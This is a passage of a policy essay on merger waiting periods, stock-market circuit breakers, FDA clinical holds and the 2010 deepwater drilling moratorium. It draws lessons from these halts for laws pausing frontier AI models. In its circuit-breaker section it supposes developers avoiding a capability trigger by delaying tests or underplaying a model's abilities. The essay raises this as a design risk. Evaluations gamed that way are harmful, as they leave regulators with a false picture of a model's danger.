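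The agencies learn of violations from the news, competitors, customers, suppliers and sometimes the companies themselves. In fiscal 2025, they received 31 late filings for deals that had closed. They generally don't seek a penalty for a first, inadvertent failure if the company files promptly and explains what happened. An AI developer that used a model for research during a waiting period would be jumping the gun in much the same way, but fewer outsiders would be in a position to notice than in a merger, where an oil company's suppliers, for example, can tell when somebody new is giving the orders.

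### The expanded form of 2025

The first 30 days are useful only if the agencies learn enough from the form to pick out the deals that need a closer look. By 2025 they had used a form for nearly 50 years that they considered inadequate for modern mergers. A new form took effect on February 10, 2025, and required companies to report more about the deal, their structure and the markets in which they compete.

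The FTC's new merger filing form was required for about a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce challenged the rule that introduced it, and a federal court in Texas vacated the rule on February 12, 2026. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act lets the FTC demand only what is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a merger may be illegal. Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay* explains that the court found the agency had not shown that the form met that test, or that its benefits reasonably outweighed its costs. The FTC had estimated that the new form cost companies three times as much to complete as the old one.

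The appeals court declined to keep the new form in force during the appeal, so the old form is back in effect, though companies may still use the new one. MLex's *Court stays proceedings in US FTC appeal of US Chamber win* (2026) reports that the appeal is on hold through December 31, 2026. The agencies have asked for public comments, and the FTC is considering a new rule. Congress could avoid some of this trouble in an AI law by listing the most important items, such as test results and access to the model, in the statute instead of leaving a regulator to justify each one in court.

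### What happened when smaller deals no longer had to report

In 2001 Congress abruptly raised the size threshold from around $10–15 million to $50 million. This exempted thousands of deals from notification and the waiting period, though harmful mergers of that size remained illegal.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) uses the amendment as a natural experiment, comparing newly exempted deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, from 1994 to 2011. Within each group, it also compares mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to harm competition, with mergers across industries. An economic boom or wave of takeovers should raise all four kinds of merger. If companies were responding to the lack of review, the increase should appear mainly among newly exempt mergers within the same industry.

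After some deals became exempt from notification, notifications fell by 70%. Investigations of the newly exempt deals dropped almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. In the *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018), Wollmann uses an estimate of 324 additional mergers between competitors each year, involving companies with about $53 billion in revenue over ten years. The results barely changed when he left out software companies or deals worth more than $150 million. Presumably the old requirement had worked mainly by deterring deals that companies expected the agencies to notice.

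In *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) pointed out that more mergers between competitors don't necessarily mean more harm. Wollmann had sorted companies by standard industry codes, which are often at least ten times as broad as the markets that antitrust officials examine, so two funeral homes in different states share a code even though they have no customers in common. Some of the new deals may have been efficient ones that the cost of filing had previously deterred. Stapp also noted that the agencies had blocked only 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 afterward, too few to reveal any effect on blocked deals. Wollmann had made some of the same concessions, writing that the findings alone didn't favor one policy over another.

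Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, partly answers Stapp. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so they use clinics close to home, and buying one small clinic can create a local monopoly. The study covered about 4,000 changes in clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, about half of them reportable. When a reportable purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC forced the buyer to give up clinics in up to about 90% of cases. For exempt purchases the rate was close to zero, even when the buyer gained a monopoly.

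Patients' survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%, and their hospitalization rates rose by 4 points from 64%, after exempt purchases that greatly increased local concentration. Wollmann estimates that making every dialysis deal reportable would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion for $10 million in extra agency costs. Those totals come from a model and exclude the companies' filing costs. Dialysis is also unusual in having small local markets and prices mostly set by Medicare. Still, the gap between reported and unreported deals is so wide that notification must account for much of it.

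Companies seem to behave differently when their mergers fall below the reporting threshold. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* found that after 2001, deals with undisclosed prices increased by nearly 50% relative to deals with published prices. Some law firms had warned clients that an announcement could alert the agencies to a merger they might otherwise miss.

A company can also restructure a deal. Instead of buying the AI chipmaker Groq, NVIDIA took a nonexclusive license to its technology and agreed to hire its key employees. The two companies apparently made no filing. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested in a letter to NVIDIA that this arrangement may have illegally avoided the Act, as HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) recounts. The FTC's rules require officials to disregard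 devices meant to avoid notification and to look at the substance of a deal, but that brings officials' judgment back into a system that is supposed to rely on plain numbers.

### The cost to harmless deals

Business lawyers have complained about the Act from the start, and one wrote that regulation writers had descended "like a swarm of locusts". They object that thousands of companies wait so that the agencies can find a few dozen suspicious deals. In fiscal 2025, the agencies took action against fewer than one in a hundred reported deals. Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Significant Federal Merger Enforcement Developments* notes that complying with a second request can cost millions of dollars in legal fees. Critics add that an agency able to hold up an entire deal can extract concessions it could never win in court.

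Baer replied that officials often can't tell which mergers are harmless until they have seen them. In 1979, drawing on a year of filings, the agencies had also exempted many very small deals, which cut notifications by about a fifth. As for leverage, Baer said that companies could appeal a dispute over compliance to a senior official, and that federal courts had needed to decide only one such dispute in 20 years. That record may understate the agencies' leverage, because a company in a hurry to close may give in instead of suing.

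The agencies can grant early termination to spare harmless deals the full waiting period, and in 2016 they granted it to four out of five companies that asked. Between fiscal 2022 and 2024, they granted it eight times out of nearly 3,000 requests. The Act does not require them to clear any deal before day 30, so companies with harmless deals could lose two or three weeks because officials had changed their practice, and they had no remedy.

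For most merging companies, a month's wait is tolerable given the dialysis study's findings. The second request is more burdensome, and the agencies are trying to shorten that stage. Under the Justice Department's new procedure, companies first hand over the documents most likely to settle the matter. The Antitrust Division can then close the case, narrow its request or insist on full compliance. The law firm Akin found that reviews were already getting shorter in 2026 before that change.

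### What an AI waiting period could borrow

An automatic waiting period needs a threshold that companies can check themselves. A deal's price works reasonably well, and training compute, such as the 10^26 operations in the FRONTIER Act, would have the same advantage. But price is a poor guide to market power in dialysis, and compute may be an equally poor guide to a model's capabilities. Wollmann's results also suggest that developers would do more work below the threshold and perhaps publish less about it. For mergers, Wollmann proposes a simpler disclosure for small deals. An AI law could likewise ask for a short notice about smaller models and keep the full waiting period for the largest.

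The rule about compliance may be the most useful part to copy. If the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes began when a model finished training, a developer could hand over its test results in the last week and leave the reviewers almost no time. If the period began only when the reviewers had the results and working access to the model, the developer would want to deliver both quickly. Somebody would then have to decide when a submission was complete. Under merger law, a senior official who isn't responsible for the case decides first, and the courts can settle any remaining dispute.

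Reviewers also need to be ready to start reading on the first day. Until 1995, the FTC and the Justice Department spent an average of more than 17 of the first 30 days deciding which of them should handle a contested case. New procedures cut that to about ten days, and the FTC then needed 40% fewer second requests. An AI law could name the responsible agency in advance, but supplying the expertise would be harder. Merger staff have handled thousands of filings and know roughly what a harmful merger looks like, while people who test frontier models are still working out what to look for.

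When the waiting period ends, the government must either go to court or let the company proceed. In a merger case, its lawyers can ask a judge to apply a standard that courts have used for more than a century. A reviewer who had only become worried about an AI model by day 60 would need a comparable standard. Without one, the wait would end with the model in use and the government still preparing a lawsuit, as it did against El Paso. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies, whereas El Paso was able to give back the pipeline company.

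## Trading halts: ten-day suspensions and circuit breakers

US stock markets have two kinds of trading halt. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, can issue an emergency order that stops trading in one company's shares for up to ten days. Since 1988 the exchanges have also had circuit breakers, which stop trading in every stock when prices fall by a set amount. A circuit breaker doesn't require an official to identify a danger, because the exchanges have agreed on the threshold in advance, but traders can see when prices are approaching it.

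### Thirty-seven orders against one company

Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the SEC can suspend trading "summarily", meaning without notice or a hearing, "for a period not exceeding ten days". It only has to believe that the public interest and the protection of investors require the suspension. From 1944, the SEC interpreted the limit as applying to each order separately. When an order expired, it reviewed the matter and often issued another, and successive orders kept one company's shares suspended for 13 years.

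The practice ended because of a mining company called Canadian Javelin. The SEC suspended trading in its stock in November 1973, apparently over misleading press releases, and kept it suspended until January 1975. The SEC suspended trading again that April, after Canadian police opened an investigation into manipulation of the stock, and issued 37 orders in a row, which lasted until May 1976. Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares and had traded the stock heavily, sued the SEC and argued the case himself.

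In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the SEC had exceeded its authority. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for six of them, held that the SEC could suspend trading in a stock for at most ten days over any single set of circumstances, however often it reconsidered them. The SEC's reading of the law would have let it suspend trading indefinitely without a hearing.

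Rehnquist also noted that wherever the Act allowed a longer restriction, such as suspending a security's registration for up to 12 months, it required notice and a chance to be heard. He therefore found it hard to believe that Congress had allowed endless extensions of the ten-day power without mentioning them. He concluded that the ten days were for emergency action while the SEC prepared a slower remedy, such as an injunction. The SEC complained that injunctions took time and evidence, but it had sought one against Canadian Javelin when it began the first series of orders.

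The SEC's best argument was that Congress knew about the practice, since the agency had told a House subcommittee about it in 1963 and a Senate committee had accepted the agency's interpretation. Rehnquist replied that a few statements in thousands of pages of legislative documents could not change a plain limit. Justice Harry Blackmun gave those statements more weight and would have allowed successive orders in a real emergency, such as when the SEC could not warn the public about a suspected manipulation within ten days.

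The Court left open whether a second emergency could justify a second order. This gives an agency a reason to present old facts as new ones. The SEC had offered three grounds for its second series of orders: the manipulation, a change of management and the company's failure to file reports. The Court doubted that these were independent and pointed out that even three good reasons would leave 34 orders unexplained.

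Justice William Brennan thought the ruling would have no force unless the SEC had to explain each suspension. The SEC's public notices contained only a standard sentence about the public interest. When the SEC finally agreed to hear Sloan, it required him to state under oath why its conclusions were wrong without having disclosed them, which Brennan called "obscurantism run riot."

A rule against renewal without new facts would be easier to get around in AI, because people testing a halted model will keep learning new things about it. The FRONTIER Act's bar on repeated provisional orders could have this problem, and Brennan's remedy of written reasons for each order would help. Court review is harder to provide, because a suspension this short will nearly always expire before a court can decide whether it was legal. For that reason, the Supreme Court heard the Canadian Javelin case even though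 the last suspension had been over for two years when it ruled.

### From the crash of 1987 to percentage triggers

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that parts of the market had in effect stopped by themselves because there were not enough buyers. It argued that planning a halt was better than relying on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and several large trading firms prepared at the SEC's request, includes this quotation.

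A planned halt gives brokers time to reach their clients, take new instructions and collect the cash that backs their trades. It may also interrupt a panic. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare a market in free fall to a bank run, in which people rush to get out because others are doing so. They describe circuit breakers as the standard but poorly understood tool against such runs.

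The 1987 crash provided no clear evidence that trading halts work. *Critical Market Crashes*, a survey of research on crashes, points out that France, Switzerland and Israel already had strict circuit breakers and still suffered some of the largest losses. This is only weak evidence against halts, because those countries may have differed from the others in many ways.

The exchanges have rewritten the US triggers several times since:

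| Rules from | First trigger | Second trigger | Third trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow (12%): 1 hour | 400 points (19%): 2 hours | None |
| January 1997 | 350 points (5.4%): 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%): 1 hour | None |
| April 1998 | 10%: up to 1 hour | 20%: up to 2 hours, or the rest of the day | 30%: rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7% on the S&P 500: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |

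The rules set their triggers in points, so the percentages for 1988 and 1997 apply only to when the rules were new. As share prices rose, each point represented a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the triggers in 1997, but not by nearly enough.

Circuit breakers halted trading for the first time on October 27, 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, by then only 4.54% of the index, and trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes. That set off the second trigger, which closed the market for the day because it came within the last hour of trading.

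SEC staff concluded that the first halt had been unnecessary. Prices had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that buyers were running out. The two triggers were also close together, and traders knew that the second could stop trading until morning. The industry thought this may have added to the selling after the first halt. The next April, the exchanges switched to percentage-based triggers, set at declines of 10, 20 and 30 percent.

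Those thresholds turned out to be too high. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. Some shares sold for a single cent. The fall never reached the 10% needed for the first trigger, which didn't apply after 2:30 p.m. in any case. Trading in the main stock index future, a contract on the future level of the S&P 500, paused only once, when the Chicago exchange's own software stopped it for five seconds. Prices turned around at about that time. A very short halt may have been enough to stop the fall, though one episode can't establish that.

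The 2010 crash led to the lower triggers of 2012 and to halts for individual stocks. The SEC approved the first single-stock breakers in June 2010. On May 31, 2012, it approved a plan to replace them with price bands, which it describes in *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. The bands follow a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If a large company's shares have averaged $100 and its band is 5%, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. A price band can stop a mistaken trade at one cent without closing the whole market.

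The history of the point triggers suggests that fixed numbers in AI law could become outdated. As the stock market grew, a 350-point fall became small enough to happen on an ordinary bad day. The exchanges fixed this by recalculating the triggers from a recent price, at first every quarter and now every day. A 10^26 compute threshold would instead cover too little as training methods improve. It could not be updated from a figure like yesterday's closing price, so somebody would have to keep judging how much capability a given amount of compute can produce.

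### From an index level to a halt

Suppose the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, closes at 7,000 on a Monday. Early on Tuesday, a central data processor calculates the three triggers from that figure: 6,510 (a fall of 7%), 6,090 (13%) and 5,600 (20%). The processor checks the index once a second from 9:30 a.m., when the market opens.

The index falls to 6,510 at 11:00 a.m. The processor sends a message to the exchanges, which stop trading in every stock until 11:15. Each stock then reopens with an auction that matches buyers and sellers at a single price. If the index recovers to 6,600 and then drops below 6,510 again, trading continues, because each of the first two triggers can halt trading only once a day. A fall to 6,090 would cause another 15-minute halt.

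The first two triggers don't apply from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close, according to the SEC's investor guide, *Stock market circuit breakers*. After that, only a fall to 5,600 would stop the market, and it would stay closed until Wednesday. Nobody at the SEC or the exchanges has to decide anything during this sequence.

### The four halts of March 2020

The exchanges first used the 2012 triggers when the covid-19 pandemic reached the United States. The 7% trigger stopped the market four times in eight trading days.

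| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after the open | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Each time, the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds. The Chicago futures exchange was about a minute late because its staff learned of the halt by telephone and stopped trading by hand. About 4,400 contracts traded during that delay.

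The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. It measured second-to-second changes in quoted prices and compared the four halt days with January 2020 and with the other turbulent days between February 24 and May 1. Prices moved more on the halt days, but the movement subsided soon after trading resumed. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group also concluded that volatility after the halts was near January levels, but its analysis shows this only for exchange-traded funds. Volatility in ordinary stocks settled at the level of the other turbulent days.

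A study by the World Federation of Exchanges also found that returns stabilized and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Both studies come from the industry that runs the halts. More importantly, a volatile opening often settles on its own, and nobody knows what would have happened on those mornings without a halt.

On three of the four days the market closed below the level at which the exchanges had stopped it. The halts are meant to keep trading orderly while prices fall, so these closes don't show that they failed. But Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, asked in comments to MIT Sloan whether it was necessary to stop the market so often during a major shock to the economy itself. Fifteen minutes is long enough to find more buyers, but not to learn how bad the pandemic would be.

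The exchanges later asked the SEC to make the triggers permanent. The proposal before the SEC in 2022 also required participation in industry-wide tests and, after any halt, a report to the agency with analysis and recommendations. Presidents mostly ignored a similar reporting requirement under Taft-Hartley.

### China's four-day experiment

In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It tripped on January 4 and January 7, two of its first four trading days, and China then abolished it.

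The second trigger was only two percentage points beyond the first. An investor who still wanted to sell after the pause had good reason to do so immediately, because a small further drop would shut the market until the next day. An advisory subcommittee told the SEC in 2016 that there was some evidence that selling intensified as the decline approached 7%, because people were trying to trade before the market closed. In New York on October 27, 1997, the gap between the two triggers was similarly small, at about 2.6 percentage points, and the market fell from the first to the second in less than half an hour of trading.

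*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined January 4 and 7, including the spillovers between China's two main classes of shares. It found that the halts failed to stabilize the market. Prices took longer to reflect new information, and volatility and speculation increased. Individual investors dominate Chinese trading, so a market of professionals might react differently. The study also covers only two days, and prices might have fallen steeply on those days under any rules.

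### The magnet effect

Economists call this rush a "magnet effect" because the trigger seems to pull prices toward it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam worked out the theory in a 1994 model. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) summarizes the result: traders who expect a halt trade earlier, even though the timing is worse for them, and this can make prices swing more.

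A fund that has to sell a large block of shares by the end of the day would normally spread the sale over several hours to avoid pushing down the price. If a halt looks likely, the fund may not get those hours, so it sells everything immediately and accepts a lower price. When many funds do this, their selling causes the halt they feared, even if none of them panics or misunderstands anything.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result in a different way. In its model, optimistic investors borrow to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. They can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so they have to reduce their debts before it begins, which leaves pessimists to set the price. As the market nears the trigger, volatility rises sharply, trading surges and a halt becomes more likely. Market data supported these predictions.

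Circuit breakers can leave investors better or worse off overall, according to the abstract of an earlier draft quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). They do harm if most investors trade to share risk, because they interfere with that trading, and may help if many are speculating irrationally.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. Much of it comes from daily price limits on individual stocks, which forbid trades beyond a certain price but don't stop trading. Studies of the Taiwan and Korean exchanges looked for a magnet effect in trade-by-trade data, and *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) draws on several of them in its analysis of Chinese stocks. *The cooling-off effect*, which also used trade-by-trade data from China, found the opposite of a magnet effect. So price limits may attract prices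 in one market and slow them down in another.

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at the US triggers of 7% and 13%. On March 11, 2020, the S&P 500 fell by at most 6.07%. On the four halt days, it dropped past 7% after trading resumed but never reached 13%, although it came close on March 16. The Working Group took this to mean that prices settled independently of the triggers. One member had also sat on the advisory subcommittee, which had wanted the first trigger raised to 10%, but now agreed that 7% was fine.

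This is a weak test because three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, leaving traders little time to rush. The March 18 halt is more informative because prices slid for about two hours beforehand. For most groups of stocks, traders were still offering about as many shares at the best available prices in the minutes before that halt as in January. That counts against a rush, but it is a single case. The Working Group had no data on the 20% trigger, which closes the market for the day, giving traders the strongest reason to hurry.

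South Korea has had more cases in 2026 than the United States has had in its whole history. Its circuit breaker has three stages, triggered when the KOSPI, the main share index, falls by 8, 15 and 20%. A milder halt, called a sidecar, suspends computer-driven program trading for five minutes. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, counted 43 sidecars on the KOSPI by July 30, against 26 during the 2008 financial crisis. Industry officials told Lee that stocks had often kept falling after a sidecar until they triggered the circuit breaker too.

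The KOSPI closed at about 6,756 on July 27, which put the next day's 8% trigger at about 6,215. On July 28 the index opened 5.26% down, and the exchange activated a sidecar soon afterward. At 10:16 a.m., with the index at 6,212, the exchange stopped all trading for 20 minutes and then held a ten-minute auction, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The KOSPI still ended the day down 10.84%. The next day the exchange activated another sidecar and then the year's eighth circuit breaker, according to IANS's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026).

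By the fall, people were openly doubting the sidecar, the milder halt, as in the Korea Herald's *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (2026). On November 6, three minutes after the opening, the exchange used the circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

These figures don't prove a magnet effect, because a steep fall passes through both levels whatever traders expect. There were 43 sidecars and at most eight circuit breakers by the end of July, so most sidecars didn't lead to a full halt. The Korean record does suggest that a halt can become routine, much as the Taft-Hartley procedure did on the Atlantic docks.

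### A developer near a threshold

An automatic trigger tied to the S&P 500 takes the decision away from officials, so nobody can lobby them over whether to halt trading, and no agency can extend a 15-minute halt for 13 years. The disadvantage is that everyone can prepare for it. The SEC's ten-day order arrives without warning, but it depends on the restraint of the people who issue it.

How AI developers prepared for a halt would depend on whose model could trigger it. Suppose a law stopped all frontier training as soon as any company's model reached a certain score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Developers would be in a similar position to the traders. A company that expected a rival to reach the score in March would want to finish its own training run in February. It might cut its safety testing short to do so, and its new model might be the one that reached the score. A halt with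 an announced starting date would create a similar rush.

A threshold that applied only to a developer's own model would probably have a different effect, because no single trader controls the S&P 500, but a developer decides how much compute to use. The developer could stop just short of 10^26 operations, much as companies apparently did more mergers below the reporting threshold after 2001. If the trigger were a test score, the developer could delay the test or make less effort to draw out the model's full abilities, which would avoid the trigger without making the model any safer.

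Some stock market remedies would carry over. Warning levels should be far enough apart that reaching the first doesn't set off a dash for the second, and the first halt should be short enough that being caught in it isn't a disaster. A legislature could also apply the halt to training runs already under way so that nobody gains by starting early, an option exchanges mostly lack. A regulator could watch each of the few frontier developers for signs of a rush, whereas an exchange has to deal with millions of investors.

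Circuit breakers are an imperfect model for a pause in AI development. They are triggered by a market index that everyone can see every second and that the exchanges agree on how to calculate. A model's capabilities become known only when somebody, usually the developer, tests for them, and experts can disagree about the results. Circuit breakers also address a danger that comes partly from haste, so time alone may help. Time alone may also help with a race between AI companies, but it doesn't make a model that can help someone build a weapon any less dangerous.

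Rushing to act before a halt also has different consequences in trading and AI development. A fund that sells too early can buy the shares back when the market reopens, though perhaps at a loss. A developer that rushes a model through training before a halt still has the model once the halt begins, and its researchers can use it throughout unless the halt also covers internal use.

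## Safety halts: drug trials, offshore drilling and aircraft

Safety halts stop an activity because it may injure people or damage the environment. They usually last until somebody supplies missing evidence, makes a repair or writes a new rule. How long that takes depends a good deal on who has to do the work.

### Thirty days before a drug's first test in people

A company or university that wants to test a new drug in people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application describing the drug, the animal studies and the planned trial. Under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency agrees. As with a merger, the trial can go ahead if officials do nothing.

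The FDA can stop a drug trial by issuing a "clinical hold", which delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way. The director of the division reviewing the drug can impose a hold by telephone, without going to a judge. Nobody new may then receive the drug, and patients already taking it should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

In small, early (Phase 1) trials, the FDA can impose a hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the researchers aren't qualified, or if the brochure that informs researchers about the drug is misleading or incomplete. It can also do so if the application lacks the information needed to judge the risks, or if a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring. In later trials, the FDA can also impose a hold if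 the design clearly can't meet the trial's aims.

The ground about missing information is the most interesting one for AI because the FDA can use it without showing that a drug is dangerous. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* (investigational new drug) gives the example of a product whose impurities the applicant hasn't described well enough for anyone to assess the hazard. An official acting under the FRONTIER Act would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas a reviewer with the FDA's power could keep a model out of use just because its developer hadn't supplied the test results.

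Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the applicant before ordering a hold. The order must identify the trials it covers and briefly explain the reason for the hold, and the FDA must send a written explanation within 30 days. Once the applicant has answered every objection and asked for the hold to end, the FDA has 30 days to reply in writing, with reasons, a deadline Congress added in 1997. An applicant who disagrees with the hold can ask for reconsideration.

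If the FDA misses that deadline, however, the hold stays in place, whereas a trial can begin if the agency doesn't respond within the first 30 days. This difference seems sensible, since by the time of a hold somebody has identified a specific problem, but it leaves the applicant dependent on an agency that may be slow.

### How often the FDA says no

In fiscal 2013 the FDA's drug center received 1,410 first applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. It lifted 64 of those holds within a year, after a median of 111 days. More than 95% of the applications therefore became active within about a year, even though the FDA intervened roughly four times as often as merger reviewers issue second requests.

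Nearly half of those holds involved product quality, and the most common fault was a missing certificate showing what the drug or its ingredients contained. When reviewers objected to the treatment plan, they usually wanted better safeguards, such as rules for when to stop giving the drug. Applicants could often fix these problems without new research. Most of the holds had little to do with injuries a drug had already caused. We can't tell from the figures how many injuries the holds prevented, because nobody ran the stopped trials.

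Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reports 380 holds at the FDA's drug center in fiscal 2022, up from 198 in 2012. About a third of the 380 were partial holds, which stop only some of the trials under an application. These counts include holds on trials already running, so they aren't comparable with the 125. At the FDA's separate center for biological products, holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022.

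Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, complained to the Pink Sheet that the agency's questions tend to arrive around day 29 and that some trials never get off hold, even after several rounds of questions. Skeptics suspect that reviewers use the questions to buy time because the first deadline is so short. Peter Marks, who then ran the biological products center, blamed inexperienced applicants and incomplete files, but conceded that his staff's workload played a part. Both accounts could be true. A reviewer who has read half a file by day 29 can either let the trial start or find a reason to stop it, and stopping it is safer for the reviewer.

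Applicants rarely sue, but the gene therapy company Regenxbio did in November 2019, alleging that the FDA had imposed a hold without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold two months later.

The FDA is now trying to reduce holds by reviewing applications earlier. In a pilot it opened in September (FDA, 2026), outside research institutions help companies prepare their applications, and the FDA reviews each part as it is finished. The notice that proposed the pilot, *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (FDA, 2026), kept the 30-day review period and let only the FDA impose a hold. Companies would pay the institutions directly after the pilot, and the FDA asked the public how the institutions could stay objective while working as the companies' partners. AI developers that pay for outside evaluations face the same problem.

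The argument for the pilot, that early trials take longer in the United States than in China, resembles one often made in AI policy. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), the official Karim Mikhail warned that Phase 1 trials that can take two years in the United States take nine months in China. Mikhail also wrote that companies afraid of a hold submit far more data than the FDA needs, which delays them before the 30 days begin. Ethics reviews, contracts with hospitals and the search for patients are among the other causes of much of the delay. A 30-day wait can't account for a gap of more than a year, though preparing for it may account for part.

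### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Oil poured from the broken well for nearly three months. President Obama gave the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, 30 days to report on what new precautions offshore drilling needed.

Salazar reported on May 27 and ordered a six-month moratorium the next day. The moratorium stopped drilling at 33 wells that already had permits and barred new permits for deepwater wells. Companies that supply the rigs with boats, shipyards and services were the first to challenge it in court. They had more than 11,000 employees and were already losing contracts.

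Federal law lets the Interior Department suspend drilling when there is "a threat of serious, irreparable, or immediate harm". Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana did not doubt that the department had this power. But on June 22, 2010, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, he blocked the department's drilling moratorium because he could find no connection between the department's findings and "the immense scope of the moratorium".

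The department's own documents badly weakened its case. Salazar's report discussed the special risks of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the notice to drillers applied to everything below 500 feet, a depth the report never mentioned. The report didn't analyze the danger at the 33 permitted wells, most of which had passed an inspection after the explosion. It also didn't explain why the new safety measures would take six months. Its summary implied that outside experts had endorsed the recommendations, but they had reviewed a draft with a narrower moratorium, and eight of them publicly rejected a blanket one.

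Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" He also found no sign that Salazar had considered a milder option, such as suspending each rig until it met the new safety rules.

Feldman was less persuasive on the equipment. The department had pointed to tests of shear rams, the blades that are supposed to cut through the drill pipe and seal a well in an emergency. The rams failed on three of six rigs in one study and on 7.5% of 214 pipe samples in a follow-up. He was right that these results couldn't justify a cutoff of 500 feet, but they do suggest that the trouble went beyond one rig. No one yet knew why the Deepwater Horizon had failed, so the department couldn't say which other rigs shared the fault. Officials will often be in this position just after an accident. The ruling didn't require the department to know the cause, only to explain why its evidence justified a halt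 of that size.

An appeals court declined to restore the moratorium, and Salazar replaced it on July 12. The Interior Department's account of the new order, *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling*, sets out the main changes:

| | May 28 order | July 12 order |
|---|---|---|
| What it stopped | New deepwater wells, defined as below 500 feet | Wells using certain drilling equipment and configurations, at any depth |
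| Latest end | Six months after the order | November 30 |
| Planned work during the halt | Putting new safety measures in place | Gathering evidence from industry, experts and the public on conditions for resuming |

In practice, the new order halted much the same drilling as the first. In a question-and-answer sheet published by the Los Angeles Times (2010), the government conceded that both orders applied to most deepwater drilling and could last until the end of November. The second order differed mainly in its supporting record, which included new evidence on drilling safety, blowout containment and the country's capacity to respond to another spill. No court struck it down. Judges who review a halt this way may improve the government's reasons for it without making it narrower or shorter.

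BP capped the well three days after the new order. Michael Bromwich, who ran the department's offshore drilling agency, reported to Salazar on October 1 and recommended ending the suspension completely. Salazar ended it on October 12, seven weeks early, in the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010). By then the department had issued new safety rules, and only operators that met them could resume.

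Few companies resumed drilling quickly after the moratorium ended. The department didn't approve its first permit for the kind of well covered by the moratorium until February 28, 2011, and the industry complained of a "permitorium". That month Feldman held the department in contempt for reimposing the moratorium after his June 2010 ruling. The appeals court reversed the contempt finding in 2012 because the injunction had forbidden only the May order. An AI developer could also remain stalled after a halt legally ended if resuming required an approval that nobody was ready to give.

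### What the moratorium cost

*The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010), from the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that opposed the halt, forecast billions of dollars in lost economic activity. A federal interagency study that September put temporary job losses at 8,000 to 12,000, lower than some early estimates.

Aldy (2014), in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, compared employment and wages around the Gulf before and after the 2010 spill and drilling halt. Louisiana's coastal parishes, the equivalent of counties, unexpectedly gained jobs and pay on balance, as did the parishes most dependent on oil. Florida's Gulf counties did worse, especially those south of the Panhandle, although they had no drilling to halt.

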